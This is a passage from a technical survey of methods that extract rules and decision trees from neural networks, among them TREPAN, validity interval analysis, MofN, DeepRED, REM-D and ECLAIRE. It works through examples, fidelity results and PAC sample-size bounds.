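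TREPAN's trees look smaller than they are because an m-of-n split lists several terms. Its tree for protein coding still has far fewer terms than C4.5's (36 against 155). On the voting data the two trees have about the same number (20.8 and 20.1), and on the promoter data TREPAN's has about twice as many (23.8 against 11.2).

C4.5 learned from the true labels and had no artificial inputs, so the comparison cannot show which part of TREPAN made the difference. Craven tested this by removing one part at a time, on six datasets and with trees of up to 31 internal nodes. Without m-of-n conditions, trees for the promoter dataset never became as faithful as a single m-of-n split. Trees grown best-first were no more faithful than trees grown one level at a time, and the main benefit of best-first growth was finer control over tree size.

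The version without artificial inputs is close to the simple relabelling method. It did clearly worse than the full algorithm on three datasets, including heart disease, where bigger trees often had lower fidelity than smaller ones. It did about as well on two others, one of which already had 20,000 examples and so had little need for more. It did better on the last dataset, which covered telephone line faults.

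### Impossible patients

The telephone result points to the main weakness of TREPAN's artificial inputs. The algorithm draws each feature separately, so it ignores how features depend on each other. Suppose half the patients in a training set are women, and 20% of all patients are pregnant. Drawing sex and pregnancy independently makes 10% of the artificial patients pregnant men. The network still classifies them, although its training set contained no such patients. If those classifications are odd, the tree may use some of its few splits to reproduce them.

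In the telephone data, many features were known to depend on each other, and fidelity rose from 89.3% to over 95% without artificial inputs. To reduce this problem, the version of TREPAN in Craven's thesis already re-estimates the feature distributions from the training examples that reach a node, if they differ enough from the distributions higher in the tree. After a split on sex, for example, it would no longer generate pregnant men. But on all six datasets, the trees were about as faithful as those built with a single set of distributions.

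REFNE, a method for extracting rules from groups of networks, uses artificial inputs that can differ more from the training data. *A Quantitative Evaluation of Global, Rule-Based Explanations of Post-Hoc, Model Agnostic Methods* (Vilone and Longo, 2021) explains that REFNE picks each value at random from the feature's whole range and adds enough of these inputs to double the training set. If temperatures range from 35 to 42, about 43% of the artificial patients have a temperature above 39. After dividing numerical features into intervals, REFNE looks for a value of a single feature that always occurs with the same class, then for pairs of values, then for triples. It stops at three because its designers considered longer rules unintelligible.

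Craven also tried uniform sampling in TREPAN and found it considerably worse on three of the six datasets, especially the telephone data, because the tree was refining its answers in regions where almost no real cases lie. A user who wants to know how the network treats rare or unforeseen inputs may still prefer a surrogate that is equally faithful everywhere, even if it is somewhat less faithful on ordinary cases.

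A more careful approach is to model how the features vary together. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) fits a mixture of Gaussian distributions to the training data. Each component describes a group of similar cases. Features are independent within a group but can be related overall because the groups differ.

For example, let 80% of patients belong to a healthy group with an average temperature of 37.0, and 20% to a feverish group with an average of 39.0, both with a standard deviation of 0.5. Now the algorithm has to sample at a node that requires a temperature above 38.0. Only 2.3% of the healthy group qualify, but 97.7% of the feverish group do. The shares of the two groups at the node are therefore in the ratio

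$$0.8 \times 0.023 \;:\; 0.2 \times 0.977$$

which makes the feverish group about 91% of the total. The algorithm picks a group with these odds and then draws the heart rate from that group. Most of the artificial patients with a fever will thus have the pulse of a feverish patient. TREPAN's single set of distributions would have given them the pulse of the average patient.

Sampling directly inside the node also requires fewer draws. An older method, born-again trees, draws inputs from the whole distribution and discards those that do not reach the node. If one input in a thousand reaches it, a sample of 1,000 takes about a million draws.

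Bastani and colleagues compared their trees with those of CART, a standard tree learner, on 12 combinations of a model and a dataset or control task. Their trees were more faithful to the model in every case, though some of the gains were small. For three neural network classifiers trained on medical data, the trees' $F_1$ score against the network's answers (which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms) rose from 0.949 to 0.956, from 0.964 to 0.997 and from 0.820 to 0.842.

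They also proved that, as the number of samples grows, the extracted tree approaches the one that the same procedure would build from unlimited samples. Repeated extractions should therefore converge on the same tree, though that tree may match the network poorly. Even this convergence is slow. When they extracted ten trees from a random forest (a large collection of trees) that modeled diabetes risk, using 20,000 samples per estimate, two trees had the same test at 67% of corresponding nodes on average, compared with 25% for born-again trees.

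### Five extractors on fifteen datasets

Vilone and Longo compared TREPAN and REFNE with three other methods that need no access to a network's weights. C4.5Rule-PANE creates artificial inputs by uniform sampling, as REFNE does, but passes them to C4.5. RxREN and RxNCM find the range of values associated with each class, one feature at a time. The networks had two hidden layers, and the 15 datasets each had between about 12,000 and 581,000 cases. The table gives medians across the datasets, calculated from the published scores.

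| Method | Median fidelity | Lowest and highest fidelity | Median number of rules | Largest number of rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4.5Rule-PANE | 94.2% | 32.9%, 99.7% | 2,885 | 150,534 |
| TREPAN | 85.4% | 14.8%, 99.2% | 3 | 9 |
| RxREN | 36.0% | 4.3%, 94.5% | 1 | 18 |
| RxNCM | 32.8% | 6.9%, 92.5% | 2 | 11 |
| REFNE | 24.9% | 0%, 98.6% | 8,467 | 103,187 |

C4.5Rule-PANE had the highest fidelity on all 15 datasets, but its rule sets were unreadable, with rules that typically had about 15 terms each. The extra rules improved fidelity much more on some tasks than on others. For telling pulsars from other signals, TREPAN's two rules agreed with the network on 99.2% of cases, and C4.5Rule-PANE needed 550 rules to reach 99.7%. For recognising the 26 letters of the alphabet, TREPAN's four rules agreed on 14.8%, while C4.5Rule-PANE's 13,826 rules agreed on 79.8%. TREPAN scored low on this task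 because four rules can cover at most four letters. Vilone and Longo had capped the size of its trees to save computing time.

REFNE's fidelity was low, by contrast, because its rules often left most inputs uncovered, and uncovered inputs counted against it. On a bank marketing dataset, its nine rules covered 1% of the cases and agreed with the network on all of those. On a chess dataset, none of its candidate rules reached the required fidelity of 50%, so it produced no rules. Assigning uncovered inputs to a default class would have changed these scores considerably.

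Besides fidelity and the number of rules, Vilone and Longo measured accuracy, rule length, the share of inputs covered, the share of classes that the rules mention, the overlap between rules, and robustness (whether small changes to an input alter the answer). They then used the Friedman test to check whether some methods consistently ranked above others. The test showed no significant difference on 14 of the 15 datasets, and they concluded that no method is always superior.

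That conclusion is right in practice, but the test adds little to it, and the separate scores are more informative than the ranking. The test weights the eight measures equally, although several of them give high scores to rule sets that contain almost no information. On data about whether a person's eyes are open, RxREN's single rule had perfect robustness and the best possible length, yet agreed with the network on only 34% of cases. The combined test over all datasets also has a reported Friedman statistic of −1414, which is impossible because the statistic cannot be negative.

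### What queries can guarantee

Fidelity measured on test inputs is an estimate. Learning theory can turn it into a probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the surrogate disagrees with the network on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs.

The basic argument is short. Suppose a tree disagrees with the network on more than $\varepsilon$ of all inputs. The chance that it nevertheless matches the network on $m$ random inputs is below $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon m}$. An extraction algorithm chooses among many possible trees, and one of the bad ones might match by luck. If there are $|H|$ trees to choose from, the chance that any bad tree matches is at most $|H|e^{-\varepsilon m}$. This falls below $\delta$ once

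$$m \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln |H| + \ln \frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

A decision tree with 15 internal nodes, each testing one of 20 yes/no features, can sort inputs into two classes. There are about $2 \times 10^{31}$ such trees, but the natural logarithm of that number is only 72, so about 1,500 queries are enough when $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both 0.05. With 95% confidence, any such tree that matches the network on all of these queries has a fidelity of at least 95%.

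It is difficult to find a tree that matches the network on every input in the sample. If the network's boundary is slanted, there may be no small tree that does. In *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers*, Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues (2024) therefore allow up to $k$ disagreements in the sample and build the resulting bound into a tree-growing algorithm. They applied it to language models of the BERT family and found gender bias about occupations. They still assume that the network's behaviour corresponds exactly to one of the trees under consideration, which they call a strong assumption in practice.

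Their formula for the sample size also needs correcting. The proof relies on $\varepsilon^j \le \varepsilon$ for every $j \ge 0$, which is false when $j = 0$. With $k = 0$, two candidate trees, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.15$, the formula gives a sample size of three. But a tree that disagrees with the network on just over 10% of inputs would match it on all three about 73% of the time.

A guarantee is easier to get once the tree is finished. Testing it on fresh inputs involves only that one tree, so the formula no longer depends on the number of possible trees. A tree with a fidelity below 95% has less than a 5% chance of matching the network on 59 fresh inputs in a row. With more inputs, similar calculations give a range for the fidelity of a tree that makes some errors, and they require no assumption about what the network can represent.

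These guarantees hold only for inputs drawn from the same distribution as the queries. Craven points out that a sample from TREPAN's artificial distributions gives no guarantee about real cases. But unlabeled real inputs are enough for such a guarantee, and hospitals or laboratories often have plenty of them.

Some learning algorithms choose their queries instead of waiting for random ones. *Learning Horn Envelopes via Queries from Language Models* (Blum, Koudijs and colleagues, 2023) extracts Horn rules, whose premise is a conjunction of yes/no conditions and whose conclusion is a single condition or a contradiction. The classic algorithm for this task, from 1992, starts with no rules. It adds rules when it finds an input that the oracle (here, the network) rejects but the rules allow, and it discards rules that an accepted input violates. It needs two kinds of query. The first asks for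 the class of a chosen input, which any network can provide. The second asks whether the current rules are equivalent to the network and, if not, for an input on which they differ.

A network can't answer the second kind of query, whether the rules match it on every input, so Blum and colleagues compare the two on a batch of random inputs instead. If the rules and the network differ on one of these inputs, the algorithm uses it as the counterexample. If they agree on the whole batch, the algorithm stops. With a large enough batch, the final rules are unlikely to differ from the network on a large share of inputs.

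Horn rules also cannot express everything a network can. If a network accepts an input whenever condition $a$ or condition $b$ is true, no Horn rule captures this, because the rule would need two alternatives in its conclusion. The algorithm's target is therefore the strongest set of Horn rules that follow from the network's behaviour, which is empty for "$a$ or $b$". The target rules are always true of the network but may leave out much of what it does. The algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case, and Blum and colleagues proved that reaching the target in polynomial time is as hard as learning arbitrary logical formulas of a standard type. The algorithm is fast when a small set of Horn rules describes the network exactly or closely.

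### Rules proven from the weights

When features are numerical, queries alone cannot prove that a rule holds for every input in its box, because the box contains infinitely many points and the network's output could differ at an untested one. A proof requires examining the network's internals.

*Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* tests candidate rules with a method called validity interval analysis. For example, suppose a network answers "infection" whenever the weighted sum of the hidden unit introduced at the beginning is positive. That sum is twice the temperature plus a tenth of the heart rate minus 88. The candidate rule is "IF temperature > 39.5 AND heart rate > 100 THEN infection". The method tests it by assuming that some patient satisfies the premise but has a sum of zero or less. Any patient who satisfies the premise has a sum above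 79 + 10 − 88 = 1, so no such patient exists and the rule holds without exception.

The box can now grow until its temperature limit is 39.0, where the sum is still always above zero. With a limit of 38.9, the sum can fall to almost −0.2, so the proof fails and the rule stays at 39.0.

For a network with hidden layers, the method needs an interval of possible activations for every unit. The rule's premise sets the input intervals, and the opposite of its conclusion sets the output interval. A forward pass then bounds each unit's activation using the intervals in the previous layer. A backward pass narrows the earlier intervals to values compatible with the later ones. Both passes use linear programming, which finds the smallest or largest value of a weighted sum under linear constraints. The passes repeat, and the intervals can only shrink. If an interval becomes empty, no input can satisfy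 the premise while contradicting the conclusion, which proves the rule.

The method never proves a false rule, but it can fail to prove a true one. It handles each layer of weights separately, so it may allow combinations of hidden activations that no actual input produces. It avoids the hardness of checking rules by sometimes leaving a rule undecided.

Thrun tested the method on a network that had learned the movements of a robot arm with five joints. The rules had to separate safe joint positions from those in which the arm would hit the table. Each rule started from a random position that no earlier rule covered, and was then expanded as far as it could be proved correct. One rule needed only two of its ten original limits. It classified the arm as safe if the second joint was at most 90.5 degrees and the third at most 27.3 degrees, and it covered 17.1% of all positions.

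Such large boxes fit only far from the boundary. The first ten rules covered 30.2% of the space, the first 100 covered 47.8%, the first 1,000 covered 61.6% and the first 10,000 covered 84.4%. The boundary is curved, so boxes that must never cross it have to shrink as they approach it. An approximation whose boxes may cross the boundary needs far fewer rules. Thrun remarked that networks "are their own best description" and doubted that compact and accurate rules exist for every network.

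Researchers usually classify validity interval analysis as pedagogical. *NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) does so even though it describes how the method passes intervals through the network in both directions. Craven's thesis calls the method "global", meaning that its rules connect inputs to classes directly and do not describe single units. Both classifications are based on the form of the rules, which never mention hidden units. But every step of the method requires the network's weights, so it cannot be used on a network that a company offers only as an online service. If pedagogical extraction means using inputs and outputs alone, validity interval analysis is not pedagogical.

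Rules learned from inputs and outputs alone can be checked with other methods. Thrun suggests training an ordinary tree learner on the data and using validity interval analysis to check the resulting rules against the network. The same check would work on TREPAN's rules, using an extended version of the analysis that handles their m-of-n conditions. A rule that passes holds for every input that satisfies its premise, even if the artificial inputs used to extract it were unrepresentative. A rule that fails may still be true, or it may need a narrower premise.

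## Extracting rules layer by layer

Early decompositional methods extracted rules for single units, and later ones built trees between whole layers. Both have to combine these partial rules until they refer only to input features.

### Searching within one unit

Take a unit with four yes/no inputs, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, which count as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Their weights are 4, 3, 3 and 1, and the unit switches on when the weighted sum exceeds 5. To turn the unit into rules, search for the smallest combinations of inputs that are enough to switch it on:

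- No single input is enough, because the largest weight is 4.
- Three pairs are enough: $a$ and $b$ (7), $a$ and $c$ (7), and $b$ and $c$ (6). The pair $a$ and $d$ reaches 5 but does not exceed it, and the other two pairs reach only 4.
- Every set of three inputs already contains one of the three sufficient pairs, so the search can stop.

The unit is on exactly when at least two of $a$, $b$ and $c$ are true, and $d$ never matters.

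Negative weights complicate the search. Suppose the unit has a fifth input, $e$, with a weight of −2. The pair $a$ and $b$ now reaches 5 when $e$ is true, so its rule needs the term "NOT $e$", as do the rules for the other two pairs. But even when $e$ is true, $a$, $b$ and $d$ together reach 6, as do $a$, $c$ and $d$, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ reach 8. Adding this input doubles the number of rules from three to six and makes $d$ relevant.

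Fu (1991) introduced a search of this kind, called KT, in *Rule Learning by Searching on Adapted Nets*. It looks for confirming rules, which switch a unit on, and disconfirming rules, which keep it off. For the four-input unit, "NOT $a$ AND NOT $b$" is a disconfirming rule, because $c$ and $d$ together reach only 4. In *Extracting Rules from Deep Neural Networks*, Zilke describes the search as a tree that adds one input at a time, with three heuristics that abandon branches where no improvement is possible. A final module rewrites the rules in terms of the original input features.

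These searches assume that every hidden unit is either fully on or fully off. Because the number of combinations grows exponentially, some researchers limited the number of terms in a rule. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, objected that on one of their DNA tasks even the lowest safe limit could mean examining more than 100,000 combinations. Their version, SUBSET, limits the number of rules per unit instead. It still produced 322 rules for recognising promoters and 364 for recognising splice junctions, the points where cells cut unneeded stretches out of a gene's copy.

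### Grouping similar weights

Towell and Shavlik noticed that many of SUBSET's rules were m-of-n conditions written out in full. Their alternative, MofN, looks for such conditions directly by treating inputs with similar weights as interchangeable. An earlier paper, Towell and Shavlik's *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, shows the procedure on a unit with seven inputs, A to G, that switches on when the sum exceeds 10.9:

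1. Group the inputs by weight. A, C and F have weights near 6, and the other four have weights near 1.
2. Give all inputs in a group the group's average weight, here 6.1 and 1.1.
3. Remove groups that cannot affect the unit's state. One heavy input and all four light ones reach 10.5, which is too little, and two heavy inputs reach 12.2 on their own. The light inputs therefore never matter. MofN also removes groups that make no difference on any training example.
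4. Retrain the thresholds of all units with the weights held fixed, because the earlier steps may have changed when units switch on.
5. Write the unit as a weighted rule: it is on if 6.1 times the number of true inputs among A, C and F exceeds 10.9.
6. Simplify the rule to "at least 2 of A, C and F". A rule that would need more than five simpler ones to replace it stays in its weighted form.

The running time grows roughly with the cube of the number of connections per unit, rather than exponentially.

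MofN would describe the four-input unit above with two rules, "$a$ AND at least 1 of $b$ and $c$" and "$b$ AND $c$", which is not the shortest description. It stops merging groups when their weights differ by 0.25 or more, so $a$, with a weight of 4, stays separate from $b$ and $c$. *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* avoids this by sorting the inputs by the size of their weights and trying "at least M of the first N" for every M and N. The four-input unit has ten such candidates, including "at least 2 of the first 3". A unit with 100 inputs has 5,050 candidates, compared with $2^{100}$ subsets of inputs. The search is certain to find the best m-of-n rule if the inputs can occur in every combination, but may miss it if some inputs are strongly correlated.

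On the promoter task, MofN's rules agreed with the network on 99% of the training examples and SUBSET's on 87%. For splice junctions, the figures were 93% and 86%. MofN's rules were also about as accurate as the networks on new examples. But when a network was wrong, they gave the same answer only 10% of the time for promoters and 31% for splice junctions, so they would be a poor guide to the network's mistakes. MofN produced far fewer rules than SUBSET, though its rules were slightly longer. It reduced one network with about 3,000 connections to nine rules, several of which still contained weighted sums.

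These networks were unusually easy to interpret because Towell and Shavlik had built them from biologists' rules before training them. Each hidden unit started with a name and a meaning, and its weights tended to form loose groups. Towell and Shavlik cautioned that networks with random starting weights violate the method's assumptions. Most networks today start with random weights.

### Trees between layers

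A hidden unit whose activation can take any value has no single "on" state. It may matter to one class whether the activation exceeds 0.5, and to another whether it exceeds 0.8. CRED, which Sato and Tsukimoto introduced in 2001 for networks with one hidden layer, leaves the choice of thresholds to a tree learner. It runs C4.5 with the hidden activations as features and the network's answers as labels, which might give the rule

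$$\text{IF } h_2 > 0.5 \,\land\, h_1 \le 0.6 \text{ THEN class } 1$$

CRED then treats each term as a separate classification problem. To explain $h_2 > 0.5$, it labels every training example by whether the term holds and runs C4.5 again, this time on the input features. Finally, it replaces the terms about hidden units with the resulting premises. The tree learner also does some pruning, since CRED only has to explain the hidden units that appear in the rules.

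*DeepRED* (Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen, 2016) extended CRED to networks with several hidden layers. It extracts rules that describe the output in terms of the last hidden layer, then that layer in terms of the one before it, and so on back to the inputs. It stores all these intermediate rules and merges them at the end.

### REM-D step by step

Shams, Dimanov and colleagues presented REM-D, a faster successor, in *REM* (2021). It follows the same plan but merges the rules as it goes. Suppose a network for the invented patients has one hidden layer, and two of the layer's units have activations $p$ and $q$.

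1. REM-D starts with one rule for each class. For "infection", this is "IF the output for infection > 0.5 THEN infection".
2. It records the hidden activations of all training patients and labels each patient by whether the term in this rule holds. C5.0 then learns to predict the label from the activations. Say it returns one rule, with the premise "$p > 0.7$ AND $q \le 0.4$".
3. REM-D substitutes this premise for the term about the output, which gives "IF $p > 0.7$ AND $q \le 0.4$ THEN infection".
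4. It moves one layer back and runs C5.0 once for each of the two new terms. In this network, the layer before is the input. For $p > 0.7$, C5.0 returns the premises "temperature > 39.0" and "temperature > 38.0 AND heart rate > 100". For $q \le 0.4$, it returns "temperature > 37.5" and "heart rate ≤ 90".
5. REM-D forms every combination of one premise for $p > 0.7$ and one for $q \le 0.4$. It then deletes rules that contradict themselves, and terms that another term in the same rule makes redundant.

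| Premise for $p > 0.7$ | Premise for $q \le 0.4$ | Premise after the clean-up |
|---|---|---|
| temperature > 39.0 | temperature > 37.5 | temperature > 39.0 |
| temperature > 39.0 | heart rate ≤ 90 | temperature > 39.0 AND heart rate ≤ 90 |
| temperature > 38.0 AND heart rate > 100 | temperature > 37.5 | temperature > 38.0 AND heart rate > 100 |
| temperature > 38.0 AND heart rate > 100 | heart rate ≤ 90 | none (contradiction) |

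In a deeper network, REM-D repeats steps 4 and 5 until the rules contain only input features. It does the same for "no infection" and combines the rules for both classes. It then assigns a new patient to the class with the most satisfied rules.

The second rule in the table is redundant, because every patient who satisfies it also satisfies the first. The clean-up doesn't remove it, because it only compares terms within a rule. A patient with a temperature of 39.2 and a pulse of 80 therefore gets two votes for infection instead of one. Majority voting can thus give a condition extra weight merely because substitution produced several versions of it.

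REM-D saves time and memory mainly by using C5.0, which is faster than C4.5 and produces smaller rule sets, and by merging after every layer, so that it extracts rules only for the terms left after the clean-up. Shams and colleagues could not compare REM-D directly with DeepRED because DeepRED needed too much time and memory. REM-D typically took less than three minutes on a breast cancer network with hidden layers of 128 and 16 units.

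### How substitution multiplies rules

Suppose a rule has three terms about hidden units, and C5.0 finds four rules for each term. Substitution takes one of the four premises for each term, which gives

$$4 \times 4 \times 4 = 64$$

rules. What happens one layer further back depends on how long the new premises are. If each consists of a single term, the 64 rules still have three terms each. Another round with four premises per term turns each of them into 64, for a total of 4,096. If each premise has three terms, the 64 rules have nine terms each, and the next round gives

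$$64 \times 4^9 = 4^{12} = 16{,}777{,}216$$

rules with 27 terms each.

In general, a rule with $y$ terms and $z$ premises for each term turns into $z^y$ rules, so the number of rules grows exponentially with the number of terms. In the first round above, a fifth premise for every term would raise the number from 64 to 125, but a fourth term would raise it to 256. Contradictions and repeated terms reduce these numbers, often by a lot, but the program has to form the combinations before it can check them.

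The number of runs of the tree learner can also grow exponentially. In the worst case, a tree has a separate leaf for each of $n$ training examples and therefore $n - 1$ splits. Every split can introduce a new term that needs its own run one layer back. With 1,000 examples, one run could lead to 999 more, and those to almost a million. Shams and colleagues note that C5.0's pruning avoids such extremes in practice, and that limiting tree depth or using smaller samples would reduce the number of runs further. They still describe this growth as a limitation that can make extraction infeasible for large datasets.

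### How errors accumulate

Each tree only approximates the term it explains. Suppose a class depends on three terms about the last hidden layer, and each of these depends on three terms about the layer before. The method has to approximate all twelve terms. If each approximation is right on 95% of inputs and their errors are independent, all twelve are right on only

$$0.95^{12} \approx 54\%$$

of inputs. The rules' fidelity can be much higher than this, because a wrong intermediate answer does not always change the class and errors often fall on the same difficult inputs. But later trees cannot learn to correct earlier ones. DeepRED trains every tree on the network's actual activations, whereas the finished rules have to rely on approximations of them.

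*Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* tested each layer's rules separately, using the network's true activations as inputs so that errors could not build up across layers. In a small network for rating cars, m-of-n rules matched the units of the first hidden layer about 90% of the time and those of the second about 98%. In two image networks trained end to end, compact rules described the output layer well, but no rules for the layer before it were both simple and accurate. Rules that trace the output back to the inputs also have to pass through such layers.

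### DeepRED on five networks

Zilke and colleagues tested DeepRED on five networks, always extracting rules for one class against the rest. They compared it with a pedagogical baseline, C4.5 trained on the network's outputs. They varied when C4.5 stopped growing a tree, how much of the training data it could use, and how many inputs they removed from the network beforehand. Each run had a limit of 24 hours and about 10 gigabytes of memory.

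| Task | Inputs | Units in the hidden layers | Completed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data I | 5 | 10, 5 | 11 of 36 |
| Artificial data II | 5 | 10, 5 | 23 of 36 |
| Letters | 16 | 40, 30 | 26 of 36 |
| Handwritten digits | 784 | 10, 5 | 4 of 21 |
| Parity | 8 | 8, 4, 4, 2, 2 | 12 of 12 |

Of the 141 runs, 65 (46%) failed. Of these, 54 ran out of memory, all while merging rules, and 11 ran out of time. One of those 11 extracted 275,104 rules from the digit network but did not finish measuring their fidelity within the 24-hour limit.

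Whether DeepRED did better than the baseline on the two artificial tasks depended on the problem. In the first, the class depends partly on whether one continuous feature is larger than another, which gives a slanted boundary. DeepRED's best rule set was more faithful than the baseline's and had far fewer terms. The baseline was more faithful and produced shorter rules on the second task, which a few boxes can describe because it has no comparisons between continuous features. Zilke considers DeepRED's fidelity on the first task still too low to explain a network properly.

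DeepRED did worst on the handwritten digits, where the task was to distinguish ones from other digits. One of its rule sets contained a single term and had a fidelity of 87%. Another reached 94% but needed 120,426 terms. The baseline also reached 94%, with eight terms.

On the parity task, DeepRED clearly outperformed the baseline. Parity extends XOR to more than two inputs, and here the answer is 1 if an odd number of the eight inputs are 1. Each rule must specify all eight inputs to determine the answer, so a complete rule set needs 128 rules with eight terms each, or 1,024 terms. DeepRED extracted the complete rule set from training data containing 150 of the 256 possible input combinations, and the rules were also correct on all the remaining combinations. The baseline never did better than chance on combinations it had not seen.

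DeepRED succeeded because Zilke and colleagues had built this network by hand to compute the XOR of pairs of inputs, then the XOR of pairs of those results, and so on. Each step depends on only two values, so the training data need to contain only the four combinations of each pair. With four inputs, the examples 0011, 1101, 1000 and 0110 are enough, because they contain every combination of the first two inputs, of the last two, and of the two intermediate results.

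A network that learns parity from examples may not be organised this way. In *Re-Training Deep Neural Networks to Facilitate Boolean Concept Extraction*, González, Loza Mencía and Fürnkranz (2017) trained fully connected networks with the same layers and could not repeat the result. Most of the computation took place between the inputs and the first hidden layer, and the rules for that layer depended on most of the inputs. When DeepRED was given only some of the possible input combinations, its rules were correct on at most half of the rest. The parity result therefore shows that DeepRED can recover a network's existing modular structure, but training may not produce such a structure.

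### Removing inputs first

Zilke and colleagues also simplified networks before extraction, using a pruning technique from RxREN. This technique ignores one input at a time, measures how much the network's accuracy falls, and removes the least important inputs as long as the total drop in accuracy stays within a limit, here 5 or 10 percentage points. Fewer inputs mean fewer possible terms in the last round of substitution.

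Rule sets were always shorter with the 5-point limit than without pruning, sometimes by several orders of magnitude. In eight of 13 comparisons, DeepRED finished only with pruning. Pruning had a mixed effect on fidelity. The 10-point limit gave the most faithful rules on the first artificial task but much less faithful ones on the digits.

DeepRED's fidelity improved when the share of the training data available to it rose from 10% to 25%. Beyond 25%, fidelity often fell on the letters and the second artificial task. Zilke and colleagues had expected more data to improve fidelity and did not identify the cause of the decline.

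### Retraining a network for easier extraction

González and colleagues also changed the network to make its layers easier to describe. They delete a connection, retrain the network, and restore the connection if accuracy does not recover to within one percentage point of its original level. They also use polarization, a penalty during training that pushes hidden activations towards −1 or 1, the ends of their range, so one threshold per unit may be enough.

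They tested both changes on 20 logical functions with six to 14 yes/no inputs, one of them parity. The networks had three hidden layers and computed the functions perfectly before retraining. Knowing the functions made it possible to check whether the extracted rules recovered the logic itself. One function was

$$(x_1 \land x_3 \land x_5) \lor (\lnot x_0 \land x_2 \land \lnot x_3 \land \lnot x_4 \land \lnot x_5)$$

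where $\lor$ means "or" and $\lnot$ means "not". In the original network, one condition on a first-layer unit took five rules to describe, with three or four terms each. After retraining with both changes, a single rule with one or two terms described each first-layer condition that DeepRED needed, such as "$x_1$ AND $x_3$".

The changes helped most when DeepRED had few examples. With a quarter of all possible inputs, the rules from networks with fewer connections classified the remaining inputs better than C4.5 did on 16 of the 20 functions. Without retraining, DeepRED and C4.5 did not differ significantly. The methods also differed little when most inputs were available, and none of them solved parity.

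Removing connections made the networks rely more on the remaining units and their intermediate activations. When González and colleagues allowed only one threshold per unit, at zero, accuracy fell sharply for the pruned networks. Polarizing the activations first prevented this drop but left more connections in place.

They also modified DeepRED to keep errors from spreading between layers. After building each tree and after each substitution, their version tries deleting a rule, dropping a term or merging two rules, and keeps a change only if it improves accuracy. CRED's simplification merges similar rules by keeping only the features they share, which proved too aggressive for deep networks.

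Rules extracted after retraining describe the retrained network. This mattered little in these experiments, because the aim was to recover a known function. But if a hospital already uses a network, retraining it produces a different one that may make different predictions for some patients. The hospital would have to switch to the retrained network or measure the rules' fidelity against the one in use. The same applies to MofN, which retrains the thresholds before extracting rules.

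## Using all layers at once and keeping the rule set short

DeepRED and REM-D work backwards through a network one layer at a time, and the number of rules can multiply each time they replace one layer's terms with terms from the layer before. ECLAIRE, which Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues introduced in 2021, avoids this by extracting rules that link each hidden layer directly to the network's output. It still produces dozens or hundreds of rules, because nothing in the method favours a short rule set. CGXplain, which Hemker and colleagues developed from it in 2023, penalises every rule and every term.

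### Replacing whole premises

A network with three hidden layers describes each input in three more ways, as the activations of its first, second and third layers. ECLAIRE (short for Efficient Clause-wise Rule Extraction) turns each description into a separate training set, with the network's answers as labels. It does the following for each hidden layer:

1. It runs C5.0 with the layer's activations as features. Suppose this gives the same rule as in the REM-D example, "IF $p > 0.7$ AND $q \le 0.4$ THEN infection".
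2. It labels each training patient "yes" if the whole premise holds and "no" if it does not.
3. It runs C5.0 again to predict these labels from the input features. Say the premises "temperature > 39.0" and "temperature > 38.0 AND heart rate > 100" lead to "yes".
4. It adds both premises to the final rule set, with the conclusion "infection".

The final rule set pools the rules from all layers and decides by majority vote. REM-D had to explain $p > 0.7$ and $q \le 0.4$ separately and then form every combination of the results.

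The difference grows with the length of the premise. In the earlier example, a rule had three terms about hidden units and C5.0 found four premises for each term, so REM-D got 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 rules. ECLAIRE runs C5.0 once for the whole premise. If C5.0 again finds four premises, ECLAIRE gets four rules, which already refer to the input features and need no further round. If the layer before also contributes one rule for which C5.0 finds four premises, the total is 4 + 4 = 8, whereas the second layer raised REM-D's total to at least 4,096. A whole premise may well be harder to describe than a single term, but even twelve premises would be far fewer than 64.

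Errors also accumulate less, because each final rule depends on only two approximations, one from the hidden layer to the answer and one from the inputs to the premise, however deep the network is. If each is right on 95% of inputs and their errors are independent, both are right on about 90%, compared with 54% for the twelve approximations in the earlier example. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also expect the vote to cancel some errors, as it does in a random forest, because the rules come from different descriptions of the same data.

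### A polynomial running time

Let $N$ be the number of training examples, $d$ the number of hidden layers and $m$ the largest number of activations in any layer. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues assume a learner that grows trees from the top down in a time proportional to at most $N^{p_n} m^{p_m}$. They prove that ECLAIRE's running time is then

$$O\left(d\, N^{\max(3,\; p_n+1)}\, m^{p_m}\right)$$

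which means that it grows no faster than a constant times this expression. For C5.0 they take a running time of $N^2 m$, so the bound is $dN^3m$.

The proof is based on how many times the tree learner runs. A tree trained on $N$ examples has at most $N$ leaves, so each layer gives at most $N$ rules. Each rule needs one more run, which takes $N^2m$ time, so each layer takes up to $N^3m$. Even a faster learner could not bring the exponent of $N$ below 3, because the algorithm also has to check up to $N$ premises, each with up to $N - 1$ terms, on $N$ examples.

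With 1,000 examples, ECLAIRE needs at most 1,000 additional runs per layer, whereas REM-D could need almost a million after two layers. ECLAIRE's running time can still grow with the cube of the number of examples, so doubling the data can multiply the time by eight. But a computer can process ECLAIRE's layers in parallel, while DeepRED and REM-D have to finish one layer before starting the next.

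### The benchmark datasets

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested ECLAIRE on the XOR task and five real or simulated datasets. Hemker and colleagues kept four of these six and added FICO.

| Dataset | Task | Examples | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | The artificial task with ten features | 1,000 | 10 |
| MB-ER | Does a breast tumour have oestrogen receptors? | 1,980 | 1,000 |
| MB-HIST | Is a breast tumour lobular or ductal? | 1,695 | 1,004 |
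| MAGIC | Gamma rays or background radiation in a simulated telescope | 19,020 | 10 |
| MiniBooNE | Electron neutrinos or background events | 130,065 | 50 |
| Letters | Which of 26 capital letters? | 20,000 | 16 |
| FICO | Will a homeowner repay a credit line within two years? | 10,459 | 24 |

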